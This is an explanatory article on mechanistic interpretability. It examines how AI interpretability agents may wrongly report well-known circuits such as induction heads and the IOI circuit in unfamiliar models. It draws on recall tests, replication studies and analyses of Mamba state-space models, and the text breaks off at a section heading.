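# How interpretability agents can read known circuits into unfamiliar models, and how the error could be detected

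## What does it mean for an agent to project a known circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. People have mostly done this by hand, one model and one behaviour at a time. Because this is slow, researchers have started to give the work to *interpretability agents*, which are language models that choose and run experiments on another model (the *target model*) and then explain what its parts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this kind of automation as one of six main research directions. One of its concerns about automation is that any systematic error in the explaining model will carry over to everything that model explains.

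An agent *projects* a known circuit when it reports a well-known mechanism in a network that works some other way. This may be a source of systematic error, because language models are trained on the interpretability literature, so an agent starts on a new network already knowing what people found in older ones. That knowledge often helps, but it can also lead the agent to write a wrong report that looks competent. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often projection happens.

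The induction head and the IOI circuit are obvious examples of mechanisms an agent is likely to project onto an unfamiliar model. Both occur in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. The running total is the *residual stream*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

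$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has added its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they write to it and read from it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a *logit*. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any single part added to a particular logit.

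An attention layer contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel, and heads are what moves information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ come from a softmax over the scores $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. The query-key part of the head (QK, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where the head reads: a position gets a large weight if its "key" matches the "query" at the current position. The output-value part (OV, the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$) determines what the head takes from there and how it writes it down. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are entirely separable. So an attention pattern, which is just the table of weights $A_{ij}$, reveals half of what a head does. Two heads can read from the same word and have opposite effects,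 and the IOI circuit contains an example.

The other kind of layer is the *MLP*, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding them, so they analyzed small models without MLPs. The best-known mechanisms mostly involve attention heads, partly because that is where the tools worked.

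A *component* is any part of the model that one can study alone, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers usually check a proposed circuit by measuring its *faithfulness*, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is neutralised.

### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that, when a token A reappears in a text, makes the model more likely to continue with B, the token that followed A earlier ([A][B]…[A]). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads promote "sat".

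The head cannot do this alone. When the model reaches the second "cat", the position of "sat" holds information about "sat" and nothing that ties it to "cat". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives this as the reason why the mechanism needs two attention layers: *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A share no information at the start. An earlier head has to supply the link, and it goes like this:

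1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the position just before it, and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "sat" now also carries the information "the token before this one was *cat*".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query for "cat". Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head copied, so the position that matches is "sat", the word *after* the earlier "cat".
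3. The induction head's OV part copies what it reads there and raises the logit of "sat".

Induction heads work by using keys that are shifted by one token. Elhage and colleagues traced this mechanism in the weights of a two-layer model and found no induction heads in one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues defined the induction head by its behaviour because they wanted a definition that would also work in large models, where reading the weights is much harder. When the model is shown a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens are a good test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help to predict them.

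A head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without using the usual mechanism. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also describes heads that copy whole words or concepts, alongside those that copy single tokens. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

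When an agent writes "this is an induction head", it could mean that the head passes the random-token test, that it gets its keys from a previous-token head, or only that it is somehow involved in copying. An agent could have good evidence for the weakest of these claims and none for the strongest. Olsson and colleagues rate their own case that induction heads drive most learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for large ones.

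### The IOI circuit

The other famous mechanism is a whole circuit, which performs *indirect object identification* (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit was higher than the other's by an average of 3.56.

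A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads implement roughly this procedure.

*Duplicate-token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and output the first one's position. *Induction heads* get the same information indirectly. *Previous-token heads* have already copied "John" onto the word after the first "John" (here, "went"), and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to that word. In the textbook mechanism they would then push the model to predict "went", but in this circuit their output serves mainly to indicate the position of the first "John" and that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues note that this differs from the function in the original description of induction heads, and that they did not work out how it happens.

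*S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal about the repeat, and write it into the queries of the heads that produce the answer, so that those heads attend less to "John". The signal has two parts, the name itself and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

*Name mover heads* produce the answer. They also act at "to", where they attend to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary". To check the copying, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through the heads' OV matrices and measured how often the same name appeared in the top five predictions. The rate was above 95% for all three name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

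*Negative name mover heads* attend just as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Attention patterns alone would not separate the two types. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Backup name mover heads* take over if the regular ones are disabled. Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit gap by only 5%.

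Run by itself, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit gap, which is a good result. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so something is still missing from the account. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up in the same family. A small set of heads again drives the output directly, but some of them do not attend to the two names at all. An agent that applied the published circuit unchanged to GPT-2 medium would be wrong about those heads, even though few models are more similar to the one the circuit came from.

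### What the agent does

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretability agent built with Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent studies one component at a time, starting with 20 example prompts for the task and precomputed measurements on ten of them. In each round it reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. When it has seen enough, it writes a final hypothesis with a summary of the evidence. On average it used 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. The agent also writes its own test sentences. For IOI it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", to see whether a head responded to giving in particular or to any similar verb.

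Its main tools are standard ones:

- *Attention patterns* show which positions a head reads from.
- The *logit lens* treats an intermediate state as if it were the model's final output, to see which tokens it favours at that stage.
- *Activation patching* replaces a component's output with the output it had on another input, and measures how the model's prediction changes. If swapping in a head's output from a sentence with other names destroys the preference for "Mary", the head was carrying something that mattered to the choice (with some caveats about backups and the like).

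*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop for a different object, *features*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to some concept. For each hypothesis about what a feature represents, the system writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched controls that should not, scores the results, and revises the hypothesis. In one case, the first label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised label was informal French phrasing.

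Finding which components matter for a behaviour and explaining what those components do are separate tasks, though they are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues kept them separate at every stage. They used a form of patching to find heads that influenced the ones they already had, and only then examined attention patterns and designed tests to characterise the new heads. Haklay and colleagues' agent only explains what components do, because the researchers give it the list of components from the published circuit.

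Projection is an error in the second job. Patching may correctly show that a head matters, and the agent then gives that head a role from the literature that the experiments do not establish. The patching result makes the label seem better supported than it is, because "this head matters" and "this head is a name mover" tend to appear in the same paragraph of the report.

Wang and colleagues' treatment of induction heads is a good example of what it takes to avoid projecting a known circuit. They saw two heads attending from the second "John" to the word after the first, which matches the induction pattern. To check whether these were induction heads, they ran the random-token test for prefix matching and copying. They also searched for the previous-token heads that the mechanism requires, and found two. They still listed further checks on the weights that they had not had time to do.

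### Projection, recall and guessing

*Projection* means reporting that a target model has a mechanism known from the literature when the evidence does not support that claim. Some related behaviours look much the same in a written report.

*Recall* is reproducing a published finding about the model being studied from training data. For example, Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit and their roles without running an experiment. An *informed guess* is inferring a plausible mechanism from the task and general knowledge, also without experimental evidence. Someone who had never read a paper on the circuit could guess from the Mary and John sentence that something in the model detects the repeated name.

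Sometimes the unfamiliar model really does contain the known mechanism. Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in tiny attention-only models, and Wang and colleagues recognised them in GPT-2 small, a different and much bigger network. Wang and colleagues were right to reuse the idea because they tested it in the new model. An agent that refused on principle to report familiar mechanisms would be wrong quite often.

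Two questions sort these cases: did the answer depend on the evidence, and is the answer true?

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| It depended on the evidence | A sound finding, which may be of a familiar mechanism | An honest mistake from poor or misleading evidence |
| It did not depend on the evidence | Accurate recall, a lucky guess, or a projection that happens to fit | A wrong guess, or a projection that does not fit |

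The bottom left cell is a problem for anyone grading agents. Suppose someone gives an agent scrambled measurements for head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and the agent answers "name mover". The answer is correct, but the agent could not have got it from the measurements, so it is no evidence of how the agent will do on a model nobody has written about.

An agent can end up in the top right cell even if it reasons properly. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, earlier researchers had described one head as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently see that pattern, so they checked 150 ordinary text samples and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent whose prompts all happened to come from that 42% would reasonably report a previous-token head, but its description would fail on most text. It would need more varied prompts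 to avoid this error, and more scepticism about the literature would not help.

The table's rows are not always separate, because an agent can take the first half of an answer from the data and the rest from memory. Suppose it sees a head in the IOI circuit attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and writes "an induction head, which copies the following word to the output". The attention pattern supports calling it an induction head. The claim about copying comes from the textbook description, and it is wrong in this circuit, where the heads' output mainly marks a position. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but it seems the most natural way for the error to occur, because the agent chooses a label based on some real evidence and then repeats claims associated with that label that no experiment tested.

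### Two situations with no answer key

For GPT-2 small on the IOI task there is something to grade an agent against. In two situations that matter in practice there isn't.

A model may be unfamiliar because its architecture is new. Some recent models, for instance, replace attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward and do not look back at individual positions. Such a layer has no attention pattern to inspect, so "attends from the second *John* to the first" does not describe anything in it. The model may still complete the Mary and John sentence correctly, but nobody can infer how it does so from the published circuit, because that circuit's parts do not exist in the model.

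The other is a new training regime, where the model has the same kinds of parts but was trained on different data or with a different procedure. This case is more likely to mislead an agent, because every tool still works and every familiar term still applies. But a published account of a circuit covers only the particular trained weights that were studied. Barez and colleagues report that differences in architecture, data or the course of optimisation can lead models to different internal representations. They find decent evidence that similar algorithms recur across models, but much weaker evidence that the internal representations converge. A familiar mechanism is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about a new model, which makes it hard to notice when an agent has claimed one without evidence.

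The target model's outputs cannot replace the missing answer key, since two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms. Experts take a long time to write a key, and it may not hold up. Barez and colleagues describe how specialists spent years studying toy networks that had learned group operations, a type of algebra. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

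So in both situations, a reviewer cannot tell which column of the table an agent's answer belongs in. The row is easier to determine, because a reviewer can test for it without knowing how the target model works, by altering the evidence, withholding it, or asking for the agent's answer before any experiment has run.

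## Do agents recall published circuits, and does it show?

At least one agent can recall a published circuit. The Claude model behind Haklay and colleagues' agent has memorized most of the IOI circuit, though the agent's reports show few signs of this. Haklay and colleagues discovered the memorization while testing whether the agent could reproduce published circuit analyses.

### The replication study

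They picked six published analyses, all of transformers. Two concern IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. In *Greater-Than*, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In *Acronyms*, the same model is given "Chief Executive Officer" and has to complete "CE" with "O". In *Colored Objects*, the larger GPT-2 XL has to name the colour of one object from a short list. In *Entity Tracking*, Meta's LLaMA-7B is given a list of boxes and their contents and has to name what one of the boxes contains.

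After the agent had explained every component of a published circuit, a further step grouped the components by function. The study took 6,382 tool calls. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged how well the explanations matched the published roles. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues ran a *one-shot* system, which writes its explanation once and cannot revise it or try alternatives.

By this measure the agent looked competitive with human experts, but the one-shot system did about as well. That is a little odd if the agent's answers come from its experiments, since it could run many more than the one-shot system. Maybe the first measurements were already enough for most components. Maybe the extra experiments improved the explanations in ways the score doesn't measure. Haklay and colleagues point out that comparing final explanations ignores how a system reached them. Or both systems may have had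 a good idea of the answer before they started. The scores don't show which possibility is right, so Haklay and colleagues tested the last one directly.

### What the models could recite

To test recall, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, and asked for every head it knew of and each head's role. Claude had no web access and no experimental results. Its reply is a *closed-book answer*, an explanation that a model gives before it has seen any evidence from the target. They asked GPT-5 the same question.

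The table compares both replies with the heads that Haklay and colleagues list from the original analysis. Their list has 18 of the circuit's 26 heads because it leaves out the backup name movers. In the table, "9.6" means layer 9, head 6.

| Role | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three | 9.6, 9.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | All four | 7.9, and wrongly 7.6 |
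| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | All three, and wrongly 1.4 and 2.2 | Role missing |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Both | Wrongly 0.1 and 0.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | All four | 5.8, 6.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Not in the printed reply | 10.7 |

Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in their published roles. Nobody could infer the head numbers from a sentence about Mary and John, so Claude was recalling them, not making an informed guess. In its notes before answering, Claude described the task backwards, with the repeated name as the correct completion, and then gave a nearly perfect list of heads. A model can apparently recall the heads in a circuit without firmly understanding what the circuit is for.

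GPT-5 got only 6 of the 18, and its descriptions match the paper less closely. It correctly named 10.7 as a negative name mover but described it as pushing down the subject's name, which would help the model get the right answer. In the paper, negative name movers mostly push down the correct name. GPT-5 also wrote that head numbers can vary between runs, although GPT-2 small has one fixed set of weights. It credited the work to Anthropic, which did not publish it.

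GPT-5's account of the induction heads is the most relevant error here. It wrote that they copy token features forward to continue a sequence, which is their textbook function but not their main one in this circuit. GPT-5 seems to have filled a gap in its memory of one paper with the contents of another. An agent that did the same in a report on an unfamiliar model would be projecting.

GPT-5 was also the judge in the replication study, so the grader knew part of the answer key as well.

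### Why the recall was easy to miss

Claude can recite the circuit when asked, but this doesn't establish that the agent used that knowledge while it worked. Haklay and colleagues looked for signs of this in the agent's output and mostly did not find them. Claude never said that it recognised the IOI task, and most of the explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary. Both systems also made mistakes, which one would not expect from a model copying a list it knew. Haklay and colleagues call the mistakes the most surprising of these findings, and say they could easily have overlooked the problem without an explicit test for memorisation.

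One possible reason the agent doesn't mention recalling published circuits is that its instructions told it to base its hypotheses and conclusions only on actual experiment results. An agent following that instruction has no reason to write "I know this circuit from a 2022 paper", even if it does. The instruction controls what the agent cites, but not necessarily where its ideas come from.

The one-shot system described head 9.9, one of the three name movers, as "effectively implementing a 'name mover' pattern". A system without knowledge of the IOI literature would be unlikely to use that phrase, so the recall does show in this case.

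The agent first measured the head's attention from the final "to". In a sentence where Gregory was giving something, 81% of that attention went to Joseph, and in two other sentences 87% went to the person who was not giving. The logit lens showed that the head strongly promoted the name it attended to. The agent then proposed five hypotheses, including a detector for recipients, a more general "other person" mechanism, and a rule based only on word position. To distinguish them, it tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and patched the head's output.

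In its conclusion, the agent described head 9.9 as a "human recipient identification" mechanism. It wrote that when the model reaches "to" after an action verb, the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. The agent did not use the term "name mover" in this conclusion.

Much of this agrees with the published account, but there are differences:

- The agent credited this one head with working out who the recipient is. In the published circuit, earlier heads do most of that work by steering 9.9 away from the repeated name. An agent that studies one head at a time could easily miss this.
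- It concluded that the head carries positional information and not the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite: the name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Perhaps the other name movers kept supplying the original name during the patching experiment, but Haklay and colleagues do not go into this.
- It claimed that the head works only for human names, and added that this "makes evolutionary sense". No experiment in the trace could support the second part.

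An agent copying from the paper would be unlikely to get the second point wrong, so the trace looks like real work on the data, with real mistakes. But the agent might still have remembered roughly what to look for and described it in its own words, which would produce the same report. Haklay and colleagues found that scores fell when they scrambled the agent's measurements heavily enough, so recall can't fully explain the scores.

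The agent's instructions may also have shaped the answer. They included directions to run patching experiments that test whether a component passes on semantic or positional information, and to interpret the result in either case. This distinction is important in the published account of IOI, so even an agent with no memory of the literature would have picked up some of that account from the prompt.

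An agent can also score below perfect without being wrong, because the published roles are not fully reliable. The original analysis of Entity Tracking labels 40 heads as *value fetchers*, which should attend to the object in the queried box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples and reported that only 12 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of them. One head did so in 2% of the examples. Another attended mainly to the correct object in 17%, and its output favoured a wrong object in 66%. An agent that described these heads accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the original analysis, so replication scores can favour recall over observation where the published roles are unreliable.

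### A guess about a circuit Claude did not know

Entity Tracking is also the closest recorded case to projection. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the same kind of recall prompt for this circuit several times. In every run, Claude replied that it did not recognise the circuit and could not report the paper's findings. It declined to name specific heads, but it still explained how such a circuit "would need to function", despite the prompt's instruction to admit gaps instead of speculating.

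In Claude's account, early heads bind each object to its box, and middle heads copy that binding to positions where the model can use it later. When the model has to predict what is in Box Z, other heads locate the earlier mention of Box Z, and late heads attend to it and copy the object, "radio", to the output. Claude said it based this account on the IOI circuit, circuits that copy information between positions, and memory circuits that store associations.

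Haklay and colleagues judged Claude's guess broadly consistent with the published findings, and at a high level it is. The published circuit has heads that locate the right box and later heads, the value fetchers, that retrieve the object from it. Claude's version omits that the heads in between pass along a *position*, which tells the value fetchers where to look. Instead, its middle layers carry the binding between the object and the box.

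The layer numbers Claude gave also suggest where its guess came from. It placed the early heads in layers 0–3, the middle ones in layers 4–7 and the late ones in layers 8–11, which is the layout of a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small. The published circuit is in LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, and its value fetchers sit in layers 14 to 29. The prompt did not name the model, so Claude could not be expected to know its size. It seems to have assumed the dimensions of the model that the interpretability literature has studied most.

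This was an informed guess, and Claude was honest that it lacked confirmed information. The same account would be projection if an agent reported it as a finding.

The guess succeeded partly because the published circuits resemble one another. In five of the six analyses in the study, the last important step is a late attention head that finds the answer earlier in the text and copies it. These heads have different names (name movers, letter movers, value fetchers), but the guess "a late head copies the answer" will usually be right on this set. Haklay and colleagues similarly say that the hypothesis space is small, because researchers have documented only a few well-established behaviours.

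Greater-Than is the exception, and it shows how the habit would mislead. The model has to produce a year later than 1732, which it can't copy from the text. In the published account, attention heads carry the starting year to the final position, and then MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of every later year and lower the rest. The analogy partly holds, because heads do move something to the end of the sentence. But an agent that relied on it fully would look for a head that outputs the answer, and might pick one that carries the starting year.

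Even within a single model, a head's label from one task can mislead in another. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI analysis, but in the Greater-Than analysis they are among the heads that pick out the starting year. Head 5.8, also an induction head in IOI, is described in the Acronyms analysis as a bridge that carries information from the words to the acronym. These labels may well be compatible, since a head can attend in one way and serve several purposes. But an agent that recalled the induction label for 6.9 and reported it for Greater-Than would say little about what the head does in that task.

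A closed-book answer depends only on the question. Claude had no access to LLaMA-7B when it explained the box task, so it would have given much the same explanation for any model that can do the task. If two models do it in different ways, that explanation is wrong for at least one of them.

### What the study leaves open, and what later models do

Haklay and colleagues did not measure how often agents wrongly read known circuits into a model. Doing so requires targets where the familiar answer is wrong, and they had no reason to include any. Every target in their study was a transformer that someone had already explained, so an agent that relied on familiar mechanisms would usually have been rewarded for it. The recall test covers few circuits, and the clear result is for the most famous of them.

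The agent is also a 2025 model, and much stronger ones have come out since. Nobody seems to have repeated the recall test on published circuits with a later model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used several later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, but they chose their targets to avoid the recall problem. They studied small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. Two of the available transformers perform IOI, and they left both out in case the agents relied on memorised conclusions. They add that this concern persists for circuits in naturally trained models.

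Evidence from biology suggests that newer agents still recall published work and that how much they do so depends heavily on the subject. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, can rebuild published AI tools for biology. A language model screened the transcripts of 72 attempts for implementation details that the agents had not been given, and flagged 7 as clear recall and 17 as suggestive. Of the 24 flagged attempts, 17 were at rebuilding the same tool, out of three tested. The screening is imprecise, since it flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had been given the paper than when it had not.

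In the closest look at a recent model, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of newly trained networks and asked what the networks did. Claude can't have read about these particular networks, so any recall must be of general knowledge. One experiment used networks that play Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, and Claude had to name the game. In 18 of 30 responses, it openly appealed to a memory layout that it remembered. Kundu counts finding which bytes a network depends on as reading the weights, and knowing that one of them holds the ball's position as recall. For Ms. Pac-Man, Claude found the important bytes but remembered no layout that fitted them. It named the wrong game in all seven runs, most often Breakout, though it reported low confidence.

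In another experiment, Kundu asked Claude which heads in three small language models, if any, were induction heads and which were previous-token heads. The models read text character by character and were trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Kundu removed the layers that turn characters into vectors and back, so Claude could not run the models on text and could only do calculations on the remaining weights. Kundu had measured the true answer beforehand by running the full models on repeated random characters.

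Each model had one head that clearly qualified as an induction head, and Claude included it in all 15 runs. In every run, every head it named had a higher measured score than any it left out. Claude can't have got that ranking from memory. But it did analyse the heads much as Elhage and colleagues had in 2021, without being prompted to and without naming their paper. A good researcher would also use a remembered method on new weights, which is different from remembering the result.

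But there were signs that Claude's expectations went beyond its evidence. For the Python model, Claude named four induction heads in every run, but only one passed the threshold of 0.3, with a score of 0.52. The extra heads it named in the Python and English models scored between 0.03 and 0.19, so they hardly behave like induction heads. This may be the closest thing to a measured case of over-reporting a famous mechanism, but it is a weak one because Claude could not run the models to check and the prompt itself had raised the idea of induction heads. All three models also contained a real induction head, so the experiment doesn't show what Claude would have reported for a model without one.

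Claude also missed the strongest previous-token head in the Python model in all five runs. That head is in layer 2, but Claude had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0. Kundu does not say where this belief came from. It fits the two-layer model in which Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism, where the previous-token head has to be in the first layer, but not GPT-2 small, whose previous-token heads in the IOI circuit are in layers 2 and 4. In the other two models, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 0, and Claude found it in 9 of 10 runs.

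## Can a familiar behaviour have an unfamiliar mechanism?

Yes, though new models also use the familiar mechanism quite often. Researchers have analysed several networks that perform induction or IOI but differ from GPT-2 in architecture or training. Some use the known mechanism, some use a version built from other parts, and a few use a different mechanism. None of these studies tested an agent, but they show where a familiar explanation would have been wrong and what would have revealed the error.

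### State-space models

Mamba is a well-known *state-space model*, with state-space layers in place of attention. Each Mamba layer moves information between positions in two ways. A short *convolution* blends each position's input with the inputs from up to three positions before it. The result then updates a *hidden state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that the layer carries forward through the text. Leaving out some detail, the update at position $t$ is

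$$h_t = A_t \odot h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

where $x_t$ comes from the convolution, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is what the layer reads out of it. $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, so the layer can keep more of the old state at some words and overwrite more of it at others. At "to", whatever the layer needs to know about "Mary" must still be in its state.

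### IOI in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They tested it on sentences with three names because they found results from two names misleading. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the model has to complete "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to" with "Lucas". The model got about 96% of these sentences right.

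Several experiments suggested that layer 39 was important. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first patched the input to one layer at one position at a time, using sentences with a different name. The answer changed most when they patched layers 0 and 39. Deleting each layer's output in turn also showed that these two layers mattered most, although about half of the layers could be removed with little effect on accuracy.

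They then looked for the layers that had to move information between words. They blocked this movement in every layer by feeding the convolutions inputs from the altered sentence, then unblocked the most helpful layers one by one until accuracy was back to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they unblocked. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, so layer 39 was not enough on its own. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly processes each word separately.

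The names seemed to enter layer 39's state one word late. In "Lauren went", for example, "Lauren" entered the state at "went". Either an earlier layer had already moved the name, or layer 39's own convolution was moving it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the convolution's inputs separately by distance and found that the input from one position back was the one that mattered, so the shift happens inside layer 39.

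To find out how layer 39 stores names, they averaged its state input over 50 to 100 examples for each name in each slot of the sentence. They then subtracted the original name's average and added another name's. This made the model prefer the other name more than 95% of the time, which is good evidence that the layer stores names linearly, as directions that can be added and subtracted. Averages from any of the first three name slots also worked in the other two, but swapping averages between these slots and those of the repeated names in the second sentence worked much less well. The model therefore represents a repeated name differently from a first mention. Layer 39's convolution covers too few words to tell the two apart, so an earlier layer must contribute.

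If an agent reported that layer 39 contains the name movers, it would be right that a late part of the network brings information about the names to the final word, "to". But layer 39 has no attention heads, so nothing in it attends from the final word to a name, and it takes in each name at the word after it. An agent that checked its explanation by patching the state only at the names could see little effect and wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't use them.

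Other parts of the name mover account are untested in Mamba. Mamba marks repeated names somehow, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not trace how the mark affects the choice of name, so it is unclear whether any component does the job of the S-inhibition heads. The first three names may be interchangeable because the model does not record their positions, or because other components corrected the mismatch. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also did not determine what the later layers do with layer 39's output, so it is unclear whether layer 39 raises the right name's logit directly, as a name mover does.

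### Induction in Mamba

The familiar account fits this case better. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for induction in a smaller Mamba model, with 24 layers and 130 million parameters. They gave it random sequences of the form [A][B]…[A] and measured how far the logit of B fell under *path patching*, a form of activation patching in which the change can spread only along chosen routes.

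They first replaced each layer's hidden state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. In layer 20, the drop was 0.7 to 2, and replacing the state in most other layers had little effect.

Next they traced how B got into layer 17's state. Patching the state's input at B made no difference, but patching it one token later lowered B's logit by 9 to 17. The convolution that produces this input needed both A and B. Changing what it received from A's position lowered B's logit by 8 to 11, and doing the same for B's position lowered it by 9 to 15.

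In the Mamba model, the convolution in layer 17 collects A and B from neighbouring positions and writes them into the state at the token after B. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. They seem right at the level of the algorithm, because both architectures join a token to the one before it, store the pair and look it up by its first token.

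A report would contain mistakes if it assumed any further similarity to the transformer. The convolution does the job of a previous-token head, but in the same layer that stores the pair rather than in an earlier one. That layer also stores the pair one token later than a transformer would, since a transformer adds the information about A to B at B's position. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this delay "off by one" and do not know what it is for. They saw the same delay when they tested IOI.

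Their other experiments give some reason to expect familiar findings to carry over to other architectures. They extracted features from Mamba and from Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and matched each Pythia feature to its closest Mamba feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds. By this measure, changing the architecture lowers the correlation very little, although the best matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single token.

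Whether researchers find the familiar mechanism can also depend on where they intervene. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on *associative recall*. In this task, a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and must answer "3" when it sees "C" again. They corrupted the key (the first "C"), then restored the original activations at one position between the two layers to see where the information had gone.

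In transformers, restoring the position of the value, "3", brought the answer back, as expected from induction, where the first layer joins the key to the value. The same was true of Based, a hybrid model that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention. In nearly all the Mamba models, only restoring the final position worked. Mamba therefore seemed to look up the answer in a single layer, without induction.

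Arora and colleagues then intervened inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task usefully well, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the position of the *next* key, and the state then did the retrieval. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction, if induction means an association step followed by a retrieval step. An agent that stopped after the first experiment would have rejected the familiar explanation too soon.

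Mamba could not learn this task without its convolutions. Without them, it could learn a second task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, and it did so using two-layer induction much like a transformer's. Knowing Mamba's architecture was therefore not enough to predict which mechanism it would use.

### The same architecture, trained differently

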